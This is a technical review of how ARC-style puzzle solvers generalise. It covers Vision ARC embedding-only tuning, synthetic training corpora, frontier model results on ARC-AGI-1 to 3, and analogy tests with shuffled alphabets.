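Networks such as HRM and TRM have to train on a new puzzle's demonstrations before they can solve it, so their scores combine the effects of earlier training and of training on those demonstrations. Deliège and colleagues found a way to separate the two effects in Vision ARC, then applied it to ConceptARC and Mini-ARC, two datasets the network had not trained on.

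### How Vision ARC works

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) introduced Vision ARC because many ARC rules, such as reflection and symmetry, are visual. The network has 18 million weights. It places an input grid on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells and cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of two by two cells. It then passes the patches through ten transformer layers, together with the puzzle's task embedding, and predicts the colour of every cell in the output. The task embedding serves the same purpose as the puzzle identifier's vector in HRM.

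Hu and colleagues trained the network on ARC's 400 training tasks, with 1,000 extra examples per task from RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate new grids for those tasks. They scaled each grid up by a random whole-number factor and put it in a random place on the canvas, so the network would learn rules that don't depend on size or position. Together with other techniques from image recognition, this added 27.7 points to the score.

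The usual test-time training for a new puzzle starts with a random embedding and adjusts it along with all the network's weights. It trains on the puzzle's demonstrations and 50 flipped, rotated or recoloured variants of the puzzle, which takes about 70 seconds. The network's answers are then chosen by a vote among its predictions for 510 versions of the test input. With two attempts per task, it solved 54.5% of the ARC evaluation tasks and 8.3% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

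Hu and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. With no training tasks, test-time training alone solved 26.4% of the ARC evaluation tasks. With 16, 80 and 400 training tasks, the score rose to 43.1%, 49.6% and 54.5%. The first 16 tasks accounted for almost 60% of the gain. Sixteen tasks can't contain the rules of hundreds of others, so much of what transferred was probably general skill with grids, such as copying a shape accurately.

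### Tuning the embedding before the network

The usual procedure updates the network's weights and the new embedding together, which makes it hard to tell what the network had already learned. Deliège and colleagues found that the new embedding often stayed close to its random starting values, and that fixing it at random values or at zero hardly lowered the scores. The network was evidently learning each new rule by changing its weights and did not need the embedding.

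They therefore split test-time training into two steps. They first freeze the network and tune only the embedding's 512 numbers on the puzzle's demonstrations. Then they freeze the embedding and tune the network.

If the network solves a puzzle in the first step, it could already carry out a procedure that works on the test input, whether or not that procedure is the intended rule. Once the weights can change too, the network can also learn new procedures. The embedding-only score is therefore the better measure of reuse, since the score after both steps includes new learning.

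The table shows the share of tasks solved in two attempts by the network trained on ARC.

| Test set | Embedding only | Embedding and network together (usual procedure) | Embedding first, then network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC evaluation tasks | 17.2% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| ConceptARC | 14.4% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC | 34.9% | 62.4% | 71.1% |

On ARC, the two-step procedure scored only 1.4 points higher than the usual one. That difference could be chance, since Hu and colleagues' scores varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The gains were larger on the other datasets, where the two-step procedure solved eight more ConceptARC tasks and 13 more Mini-ARC tasks.

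The embedding-only scores probably understate what the frozen network can do, because tuning may not find a suitable embedding even when one exists. When Deliège and colleagues tuned up to eight embeddings per ARC task and kept the one that best fitted the demonstrations, the score rose from 17.2% to 18.5%. Applying two embeddings in sequence raised it to as much as 20.3%.

Zhong and Andreas showed that well-chosen input embeddings can make even a random network add numbers, so there is also a risk of overstating reuse. Deliège and colleagues don't report embedding-only scores for an untrained Vision ARC. Such a network would probably do badly, since tuning would change only a single vector of 512 numbers, much less than a full set of input embeddings.

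*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) describes an earlier system that also kept its weights fixed and searched for a vector representing the puzzle's rule. This search did significantly better than test-time training of the weights on puzzles like those in the training set. On less familiar puzzles, the search doubled the system's score, but test-time training overtook it when much more computation was available. This fits the Vision ARC results, where most of the evaluation tasks the network solved required changing its weights.

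### Single test inputs and whole tasks

Vision ARC's lower score on ConceptARC is surprising because Moskvichev and colleagues designed ConceptARC to be easier than ARC. The program that won a 2020 ARC competition searches through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. It solved 21% of the competition's hidden tasks but got about half of ConceptARC's test inputs right. People got more than 80% right for every concept.

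Scoring explains most of the difference. To solve a task, the network has to get every test input right, and ConceptARC tasks have three test inputs while ARC tasks usually have one. When Deliège and colleagues counted each ConceptARC test input separately, the score after both steps rose from 37.5% to 57.1%, and the embedding-only score from 14.4% to 33.3%. The same change adds only about 0.3 points on ARC. Per test input, Vision ARC did about as well on ConceptARC as on ARC after both steps, and almost twice as well with the embedding alone. The fall from 55.2% to 37.5% is therefore not evidence of a loss in transfer, although there may still have been one, since ConceptARC is the easier dataset.

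The gap between the network's success rates on single test inputs and on whole tasks suggests that it often learned only part of a rule. If it had learned each task's rule either fully or not at all, it would have solved 57% of whole tasks. If its successes had been spread at random over the test inputs, it would have solved all three inputs in only 19% of tasks (0.571³). The actual figure is about halfway between the two.

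One cause may be the small number of demonstrations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new tasks for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with ten test inputs each. They trained a new copy of Vision ARC on three demonstrations per task and tested it without test-time training or voting. It got 17.6% of the test outputs right but solved only 2% of tasks completely. With 24 demonstrations per task, it got 77.4% of the outputs right and solved 58.3% of tasks completely. Three demonstrations apparently let the network learn partial rules or shortcuts that the additional demonstrations ruled out.

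Large language models show a similar gap on these tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested, got at least one of the ten outputs right in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in 23.2%.

### Moving and enlarging a single cell

Deliège and colleagues made two simple datasets to test the network on rules they knew exactly. Each puzzle shows a single coloured cell on a ten-by-ten grid.

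In LUCD, the rule applies up to two of four operations: move left by one cell (L), move up by one (U), grow into a cross (C), or grow in all directions (D). An operation can occur twice and the order doesn't matter, so there are 15 rules. In Moves, the rule shifts the cell by up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically. This allows 11 shifts along each axis, including zero, for a total of 121 rules. Every puzzle has ten demonstrations, many more than a person would need.

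When Deliège and colleagues tuned only the embedding, the ARC-trained network solved 67.3% of the LUCD puzzles in two attempts and 19.8% of the Moves puzzles. When they also tuned the network's weights, it solved all of them.

So although the network solves more than half of ARC's evaluation tasks, it usually could not shift a dot by a given distance until its weights changed. Its perfect score after full finetuning can't be used to judge transfer from ARC, because it could learn such easy rules from the demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations may also explain some of its 71.1% score on Mini-ARC.

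Tuning 512 numbers was not enough for the frozen network to manage Moves, even though the task is easy. This also gives some reassurance about the embedding-only scores, because it suggests that such tuning can't make the network do just any task.

### Reading the rule from the embedding

Deliège and colleagues next trained separate copies of Vision ARC on LUCD and Moves to see whether a puzzle's embedding identifies its rule. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the rule from the embedding's 512 numbers. They fitted the probe to the embeddings of 15 LUCD training puzzles, one for each rule, and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

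The probe identified the right rule for all 150 after embedding-only tuning, but for 11.3% after the usual procedure, where guessing would give 6.7%. Its accuracy rose to 39.2% when it was fitted to embeddings produced by the usual procedure instead of those from the original training.

For Moves, the probe had to estimate the two distances. Its typical error was 2.12 cells after embedding-only tuning and 2.94 after the usual procedure. Fitting the probe to embeddings made the same way as the test embeddings reduced these errors to 0.44 and 1.27 cells.

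Full finetuning solves these puzzles perfectly, so the network had learned the rules even though the probe did poorly after the usual procedure. It had stored them in its 18 million weights, where a probe of the embedding can't detect them.

Similar tests on real puzzles gave weaker but still clear results. For ConceptARC, a probe identified a task's concept in 60.6% of cases after embedding-only tuning and 21.3% after the usual procedure, where chance would be 6.2%. A perfect score is unlikely because tasks in the same concept group can have quite different rules. Deliège and colleagues also gave the ARC-trained network its own training tasks again as if they were new. The original embedding was among the five closest to the new one for 86.25% of tasks with embedding-only tuning and 6.5% with the usual procedure.

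Mondorf and colleagues examined which shared features bring tasks' embeddings closer together in the copy of Vision ARC that they trained on their generated tasks. They compared each given task with one task that shared an operation with it, such as recolouring or moving, and one that did not. The task with the shared operation was closer in 86.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Sharing a ConceptARC concept had a smaller effect (70.8%), and sharing a grid layout had a smaller one still (57.1%). When they compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure for operations was 86.4%, so visual similarity doesn't seem to explain the effect. They note that these results are correlations and don't show that the models rely on this structure to solve puzzles. One could test this by shifting an embedding towards another group and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

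### Familiar distances and new ones

Deliège and colleagues tested which new rules a frozen network can carry out by training Vision ARC on only some of the 121 moves and then tuning embeddings for the rest. Each move is a pair (h, v), where h is the distance to the right and v the distance up, with negative numbers for left and down.

The best predictor of success was how often each of the two distances had occurred in training. Let m be the smaller of two counts:

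- the number of trained moves with the same h
- the number of trained moves with the same v

Success rose sharply once m reached 2. To solve (1, 2), for instance, the network typically needed training on at least two moves that go one to the right and at least two that go two up. When Deliège and colleagues trained it on 33 moves, three for each value of h and three for each value of v, it could solve almost all of the other 88. One exception was (0, 0), where the cell stays in place, probably because the network had never seen a puzzle in which nothing moves.

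A network trained only on purely horizontal and purely vertical moves could not combine them, even though its training covered every distance. It learned (3, 0) and (0, 2) but could not do (3, 2). Here m is 1, because each distance occurs in only one trained move. Deliège and colleagues suggest that training on only one example of a distance does little to make the network represent that distance separately from the rest of the move.

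The networks also failed on distances outside the trained range. One had learned to move the cell one or three places to the right, but not four. A person who knew both moves could combine them to move it four places. Deliège and colleagues used hand-designed methods and optimisation to search for an embedding that would make the network move the cell four places, but found none. Making the network apply two moves in succession did not work either.

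They describe the results as interpolation without extrapolation. Interpolation here seems to mostly involve new pairings of familiar distances, since a distance absent from training would give an m of zero. The results resemble WReN's on PGM, where the network could often combine familiar triples in new pairs but did little better than guessing on new triples.

The embeddings may help explain why adding distances fails. The embedding for (3, 2) is close to those for (3, 0) and (0, 2), which is consistent with the network combining a horizontal part with a vertical part. For 94% of combined moves, both parts were the closest or second-closest of their kind. But the similarity to the one-step moves (1, 0) and (0, 1) is much weaker. The network appears to treat "three to the right" as a separate move rather than as "one to the right" done three times.

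### Finding the parts of a rule without being able to combine them

A model can also partly succeed despite a low embedding-only score. In another experiment, Deliège and colleagues trained Vision ARC on 49 puzzles in which a blue cell moves and eight in which it changes colour, then tested it on puzzles in which the cell does both.

With only the embedding tuned, the network solved none of the puzzles, but the colour-change embedding nearest to the tuned one was correct for every puzzle, and the nearest move embedding was correct for 99.5%. After the usual procedure, the network got 99.95% of the outputs right, but the nearest colour-change embedding was correct for only 13.3% of puzzles and the nearest move embedding for 40%.

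Deliège and colleagues conclude that the embedding had captured the rule, but that the frozen network couldn't execute it because it had never been trained to move and recolour a cell in the same puzzle. The distinction between finding a rule and executing it is useful, but the evidence that the embedding captured the rule is indirect. Tuning pushes the embedding towards whatever reduces the error on the demonstrations, and a compromise between "move right" and "turn red" may reduce it more than any other available vector. The embedding's closeness to both shows that tuning had found the relevant components, but not necessarily that the embedding represented their combination.

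### How much the datasets have in common

Deliège and colleagues acknowledge that some puzzles in ConceptARC, Mini-ARC and ARC's evaluation set may have rules similar to those in the ARC training tasks. If so, the embedding-only scores would show that the network can recognise and reuse familiar rules in a new collection. This is still transfer, but it is easier than handling new rules.

Such overlap is likely because of how the two collections were made. Moskvichev and colleagues chose each of ConceptARC's concepts because it is central to at least one published ARC task. In *Playgrounds for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Kim, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues (2022) report that 25 people made Mini-ARC's 150 tasks over two days, after spending two hours solving ARC puzzles. Some Mini-ARC tasks only flip the grid or swap colours.

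Mini-ARC also has features that should make it easier regardless of a network's earlier training. Its grids are all five by five, so an answer has only 25 cells to get right, and every task has at least four demonstrations.

Deliège and colleagues used the embeddings to match puzzles across datasets. For each of 80 ARC evaluation tasks, they found the closest ConceptARC task and checked whether its concept was one of up to three they had assigned to the ARC task by hand. The concepts matched for 36.3% of the tasks, and for 60% of the quarter with the closest matches. Both rates are clearly better than chance, which they give as about 6.3% but which is as high as 19% when a task has three concepts.

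However, closeness to a training task did not reliably predict whether the network would solve an evaluation task. For the closest 10% of evaluation tasks, the network's result usually matched its result on the nearest training task, and it often failed on tasks very far from any training task. For most tasks in between, distance did little to predict the result. We therefore can't use the embeddings to determine what share of the successes came from familiar rules.

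Vision ARC at least was not trained directly on the two other datasets, unlike many systems with higher scores. Yang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *DiARC* that a finetuned Qwen3, a language model with about four billion weights, scored 97.0% on ARC's evaluation tasks and 97.3% on both Mini-ARC and ConceptARC. But they used training puzzles from Mini-ARC and ConceptARC in the last stage of finetuning, so the scores on those two datasets don't measure transfer. On 1D-ARC, whose grids have a single row, the model scored only 46.0%, even though they used that dataset's training puzzles too.

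## Synthetic training tasks and new ARC tests

Hand-made puzzles like those Yang and colleagues used for training are scarce. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 together have only 1,147 different public tasks, so developers also train on generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24.03% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, used generated puzzles heavily.

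A model trained this way has to apply what it learns from program-generated puzzles to puzzles made by people. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) tested how well this works, taking unusual care to keep shortcuts out of their generated tasks.

### Generating 12,000 rules

Each of Nguyen and Trinh's rules is a short program with a fixed sequence of steps. One takes the three topmost objects in a grid, aligns their upper-right corners and keeps only the cells that all three cover. A computer search picked the programs from a grammar of possible steps, without a language model.

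Two programs can look different and still do the same thing. For example, flipping a shape twice is the same as leaving it alone. For 10,000 of the 12,000 rules, Nguyen and Trinh ran each candidate on a fixed set of test grids and compared its results with those of the rules already accepted. They kept the candidate only if the results differed in at least three places, even after rotating or flipping the grids. Of 89,600 candidates, 37,102 passed. Most of the others behaved like another rule or like a rotated or flipped version of one.

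Nguyen and Trinh then generated tasks with five demonstrations and one test pair each. The demonstrations of a badly made task can fit more than one rule. For example, if the largest object in every grid is also the topmost, a solver cannot tell which property matters. To prevent this, they compared each task's true rule with up to eight similar rules and with every program that differed from it in one element. Each alternative had to give a wrong output for at least two of the six pairs, so that at least one demonstration would rule it out even if one of the two was the test pair.

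In the last check, Nguyen and Trinh ran 12 shortcut solvers, simple programs that try to answer a task without its rule, and rejected every task that any of them could solve. One solver copies the output of a demonstration, another swaps one colour for another throughout the grid, and a third cuts away the background and returns what is left. If the rule is to crop the grid to the object with the most holes, but the test grid contains only one object, the third solver would get the right answer without counting any holes. The same 12 solvers had solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of Nguyen and Trinh's earlier generators.

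The corpus contains 95,993 tasks, with up to eight per rule. The checks exclude only the shortcuts and near misses that Nguyen and Trinh anticipated, and a network may find others. Nguyen and Trinh also did not test whether people can solve the tasks.

### Scores on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks

Nguyen and Trinh started from a four-billion-parameter language model, released by the NVARC team, that writes its answers as grids. The model is also trained on each task's demonstrations at test time. They kept this test-time training but gave the model various kinds of further training before it. They then scored the model on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with two attempts per test input. Each fully solved task adds 0.83 percentage points to the score.

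Their best training set contained no synthetic tasks. It had 1,920 records of public ARC tasks, with some tasks appearing twice, and included each record in 16 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions. Training on it raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, or by about three tasks. With the same trained model, better scheduling brought the average to 33.06%, partly by setting each task's time limit according to the time remaining. The effect of scheduling alone is within the variation between runs.

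| Further training of the NVARC model | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96% |
| 1,920 real task records | 22 | 31.72% |
| 1,920 real records, then a mix with 25% synthetic tasks | 1 | 29.31% |
| 1,920 real records and the 95,993 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.61% |
| A mix with 86% synthetic and 12% real tasks | 1 | 28.47% |
| 1,920 real records and 5,580 synthetic tasks | 1 | 28.06% |
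| 36,000 synthetic and 1,090 real tasks | 2 | 26.88% |

No model trained with synthetic tasks did better than the one trained only on real tasks. But most of these scores come from a single run, and repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that two single runs must differ by about 5.4 points for the difference to be meaningful, so no single row is enough to conclude that synthetic tasks lowered the score.

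The differences are harder to attribute to chance when the rows are taken together. The six runs with synthetic training average 28.0%, which is 3.7 points below the real-task average and slightly below the score of the model without further training. All six models also trained on real tasks, so the synthetic tasks seem to have cancelled much of the benefit of that training.

Some of the comparisons are unequal. The whole-corpus model apparently trained on only two versions of each real task instead of 16, so it may have had too little training on real tasks. The model trained with 5,580 synthetic tasks is a fairer comparison. It trained for 120,000 steps on 16 versions of 7,500 tasks, so its training included about as many real examples as the real-task model's did. Nguyen and Trinh tested it with the improved scheduling, and it scored five percentage points below the real-task model's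 33.06%. That gap is more than twice the random error expected when comparing one run with the average of five.

### Explaining the lack of transfer

Training on the 36,000-task synthetic set raised the model's score on new tasks from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but its score on a sample of real evaluation tasks went from 9 to 8 of 47 test inputs. On the hidden tasks, the transferred share is about −75% if the real-task model's 31.72% is taken as the best available score. This estimate is very imprecise because training on real tasks gained less than three points, and the true share could easily be zero.

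One possible reason is that the corpus looks quite different from ARC.

| | Synthetic corpus | ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output has the same shape as the input | 10.2% of pairs | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Output is larger than the input | 0.0% of pairs | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Median number of cells in an input | 750 | 100 | 361 |
| Average number of colours in an input | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
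| Black is the most common colour | 10.0% of inputs | 66.8% | 34.5% |

A model trained on the corpus could learn to produce small outputs from large inputs, which would be wrong for most real tasks. Nguyen and Trinh suggest that differences in grid size and colour use may have limited transfer, but they did not test this.

Grid size cannot be the whole explanation. The 36,000-task set transferred no better, although it came from a different generator that used every input size from a single cell to 30 by 30 equally often. Test-time training should also correct some errors in predicted output size, because a real task's demonstrations show how large its outputs are.

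Nguyen and Trinh found direct evidence that a model learned one regularity. Every input in the corpus has a strip of ten cells along its border that shows which colour plays which role, such as background or object. Real tasks have no such strip. They finetuned another language model to write programs that solve the corpus tasks, then had it write 120 programs for real tasks. After training on 512 examples, 85 of the programs failed while looking for the strip, and after 3,000 examples, all 120 failed in this way.

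The check against shortcuts also made the corpus less like ARC. In ARC-AGI-2's training tasks, 23.7% of the outputs that are smaller than the input are an exact part of it, so cropping is sometimes the intended rule. In the corpus, the figure is 0.1%, because Nguyen and Trinh rejected tasks that cropping solves. This probably did little harm on the hidden tasks, since the figure for the public evaluation tasks is 0.8%. But a filter against shortcuts can create a new regularity in the training data, in this case that cropping is almost never the answer.

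The rules also differ. Each corpus task applies a single rule, with its steps in a fixed order. ARC-AGI-2's designers wanted tasks in which several rules interact, or in which a cue in the grid determines whether a rule applies. A model could master the corpus without practicing either kind of task.

The result also depends on the starting model, which the NVARC team had already trained on 3.26 million examples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. The model may have gained most of what it could from synthetic puzzles before Nguyen and Trinh began. Their experiment shows that more synthetic tasks of these kinds did not help this model, but it does not show how much the earlier ones had helped.

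Other synthetic data can help. Zhao and colleagues generated new examples of ARC-AGI-2's own training tasks and found that they worked clearly better than other synthetic datasets, using the same HRM-like network and training schedule. These examples follow the rules of real tasks and presumably look like them as well, so the comparison does not show whether the rules or the appearance matters. One could test this by generating new tasks from Nguyen and Trinh's 12,000 rules, with sizes, colours and output shapes closer to ARC's. If the new tasks raised the hidden score, the problem with the old ones was their appearance.

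### Training a reasoning model on synthetic tasks

Nguyen and Trinh also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. They first finetuned it to give the answer grid directly, using 37,201 examples, 36,000 of them synthetic. The finetuned model scored 2.08% on the hidden tasks, close to the 1.5% that ARC Prize measured for the original model without reasoning.

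Nguyen and Trinh then tried to teach the model how to explain a rule. The training set included 1,000 correct explanations of synthetic tasks and 284 of real ones, placed where the model normally writes its reasoning. On the public evaluation tasks, this version solved 9 of 172 test inputs, compared with 37 for a version trained only on the model's own successful reasoning. It began 149 of its 172 attempts with "Solution summary.", and all 149 were wrong. Nguyen and Trinh think the explanations taught the model to state a rule without first looking for one. The two versions also differed in other training settings, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

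Changes that involved no training mattered far more. Without changing the weights, Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of a finetuned version of the model from 28.19% to 44.03%, mainly by making better use of the 12 hours of computing time and by having the model write programs that they could check against the demonstrations. A related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which they did not finetune, reached 56.67%.

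In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) raised the same model's score to 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, within the same hardware and time limits. In this system, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another stage revises their answers. Some versions also had extra training, but Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together. So a higher ARC score can come from training on puzzles, a better underlying model, or better use of the same model.

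### Frontier models on three versions of ARC

The leading companies' models have improved on ARC much faster than small finetuned ones, and the causes of their gains are harder to separate. ARC-AGI-2 keeps ARC's format but has harder tasks. HRM scored 32% on ARC but only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper by Chollet and four colleagues that introduced the dataset, reports a score of 3% for o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

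ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a set of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs for each level with the number people needed when they first played it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%.

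The table shows some of the results that ARC Prize published between July and November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
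| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Models that scored high on ARC-AGI-2 did not always score high on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and very little of ARC-AGI-3, a drop of 85 points. That drop is not a good measure of failed transfer, because ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, a new format with new demands such as exploring and planning, and because some of the drop came from the way ARC Prize ran the test.

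### One model under different test conditions

ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from move to move. The other uses an adapter for each company's models, preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table gives both models' ARC-AGI-3 scores with the adapter, so these scores are not comparable with those from the standard set-up.

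The same problem affected GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under ARC Prize's conditions.

Zeng and colleagues' software makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The second score is slightly inflated because they replayed games that scored below 80% at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Still, the model's weights were the same, so training cannot explain the 82-point gain.

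So GPT-5.6 could already work out most of these rules when it scored 7.78% on the hidden games. But Zeng and colleagues' software also supplied a method that people had to devise themselves, so the higher score measures the model and the software together.

### Signs of training on ARC

Keeping test tasks hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still be trained on public tasks that resemble the hidden ones. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that such training was probably happening for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it.

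ARC Prize's evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. It must have seen ARC material in training and recognised the format. This evidence alone does not show how much the exposure raised the model's score, and ARC Prize does not claim to know.

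Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal memorised answers only if the tasks are equally hard. Nguyen and Trinh found that the original Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the test inputs in ARC-AGI-2's public training set and 49% of those in the public evaluation set. The training tasks have much smaller grids and are probably easier, so this gap is not clear evidence of memorisation. ARC Prize's own results for the model show no sign that it remembered answers to the public evaluation tasks. It passed 40 of those 120 tasks (33%) and scored 42.4% on the hidden ones. The hidden score includes credit for partly solved tasks, which may account for much of the difference.

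Nguyen and Trinh's main experiment suggests that practice on public tasks added less than three points for the NVARC model. A leading company's model could gain more, because it may have had less earlier practice with grid puzzles, or it could gain less, because it may already solve most of the tasks.

A small network can score fairly well after training on puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, slightly more than the best run of Nguyen and Trinh's four-billion-weight model. A score in that range therefore does not require broad knowledge or general reasoning ability. A score of 95.8% may require them, but the ARC-AGI-2 result alone is not enough to establish that.

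### Learning the rules of new games

ARC-AGI-3 games give better evidence about which rules a model applies because ARC Prize can follow its moves and often its reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both often mistook a new game for one they knew from training, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves following rules that did not apply.

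In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions with the wrong theory that clicking moved its character directly to the chosen place. The mistake did no harm on that level, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first level alone would have suggested that it understood the game, and a single correct answer to an ARC task can mislead in the same way.

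GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A model with Opus 4.7's misunderstanding could not keep this up, because a false theory fails on later levels and wasted actions lower the score. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have learned the rules of most of these hidden games well enough to plan with them.

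Only part of the improvement is specific to the set-up. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The format and difficulty stayed the same, so the models must have improved. They may have become better at reasoning in general, or OpenAI may have trained them on similar games, since ARC Prize had released a public set in March.

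To separate these causes, a company would have to train two copies of a model identically, except for leaving ARC puzzles and similar games out of one copy's training, and test both on ARC-AGI-3 in the same set-up. The difference between their scores would measure the transfer from those puzzles and games. ARC Prize's published results include no such pair, so we cannot determine from them how much of the improvement came from practice on ARC.

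## Unfamiliar alphabets and stated rules

When a company does not publish how it trained a model, other researchers can only test the finished model. They can still get some idea of how it solves a puzzle by keeping the rule and changing the letters or symbols, or by asking the model to state its rule as well as its answer.

Researchers have mostly run these tests on general-purpose language models that they had not finetuned on the puzzles, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about finetuning.

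### One rule in three alphabets

The usual answer to "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" is ijl, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. A solver could also answer ijd, following the literal rule "replace the last letter with d", but most studies count that answer as wrong.

The usual rule also works in a shuffled alphabet, such as one that begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains the run j r q a h v g m. In this alphabet, xyl becomes xyk because k follows l, and jrq becomes jra because a follows q. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would see l change to the letter before it, and so would change q to p and answer jrp.

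*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) replaces letters with symbols, in a list that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `@%!` becomes `@%^`, then `#~$` becomes `#~{`. The solver sees the whole list and doesn't have to memorise it.

Researchers began using such tests on language models in a dispute over GPT-3. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 beat the average score of 57 students on most types of letter-string problem. Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. In *Response* (2023), they shuffled the alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on all but one type of problem.

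Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They made 28 shuffled alphabets, each with two to 20 letters moved, and several lists of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worst with symbols. On harder problems, which also required adapting the rule, for example to a longer or reversed string, people's average fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%.

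It is hard to predict which surface changes will lower a model's score. Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, a version of Raven's puzzles made of numbers. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, whose score went from 81.0% to 79.2% (excluding progressions, which need numbers). But its score fell to 47.7% when the missing entry could be anywhere in the matrix instead of always at the bottom right, a weakness that a test changing only the symbols would have missed. People scored 71.5% on the original matrices and 77.1% with the gap moved. GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had not simply misread the format.

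### Children, adults and four language models

Stevenson and colleagues gave letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Five problems used the ordinary alphabet, and the same five also appeared in the Greek alphabet and in symbols. The researchers ran each model about 55 times on slightly different versions of the problems.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
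|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points in the ordinary alphabet and trailed them by 19 with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more in an unfamiliar alphabet than in the ordinary one, so their incomplete grasp of the rules apparently did not depend on knowing the letters.

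Two features of the experiment may have widened the gap. The problems came in the same order in each alphabet, so people could have improved with practice, which would hide any extra difficulty caused by the symbols. The models could see their earlier answers too, but they had to reply within ten tokens, which was too short to write out any reasoning.

Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately to find out where the models went wrong. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, but with symbols they had trouble moving one place back or two places forward. Unlike repeating a symbol, these moves require knowing its place in the list. The models therefore struggled to use an order they had only just seen, rather than with the unfamiliar symbols themselves.

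The models also sometimes applied the example's change too literally. If de becomes dff, then gh should become gii, but a literal solver would answer gff. Between 5% and 21% of each model's answers were literal, compared with none of the children's or adults'.

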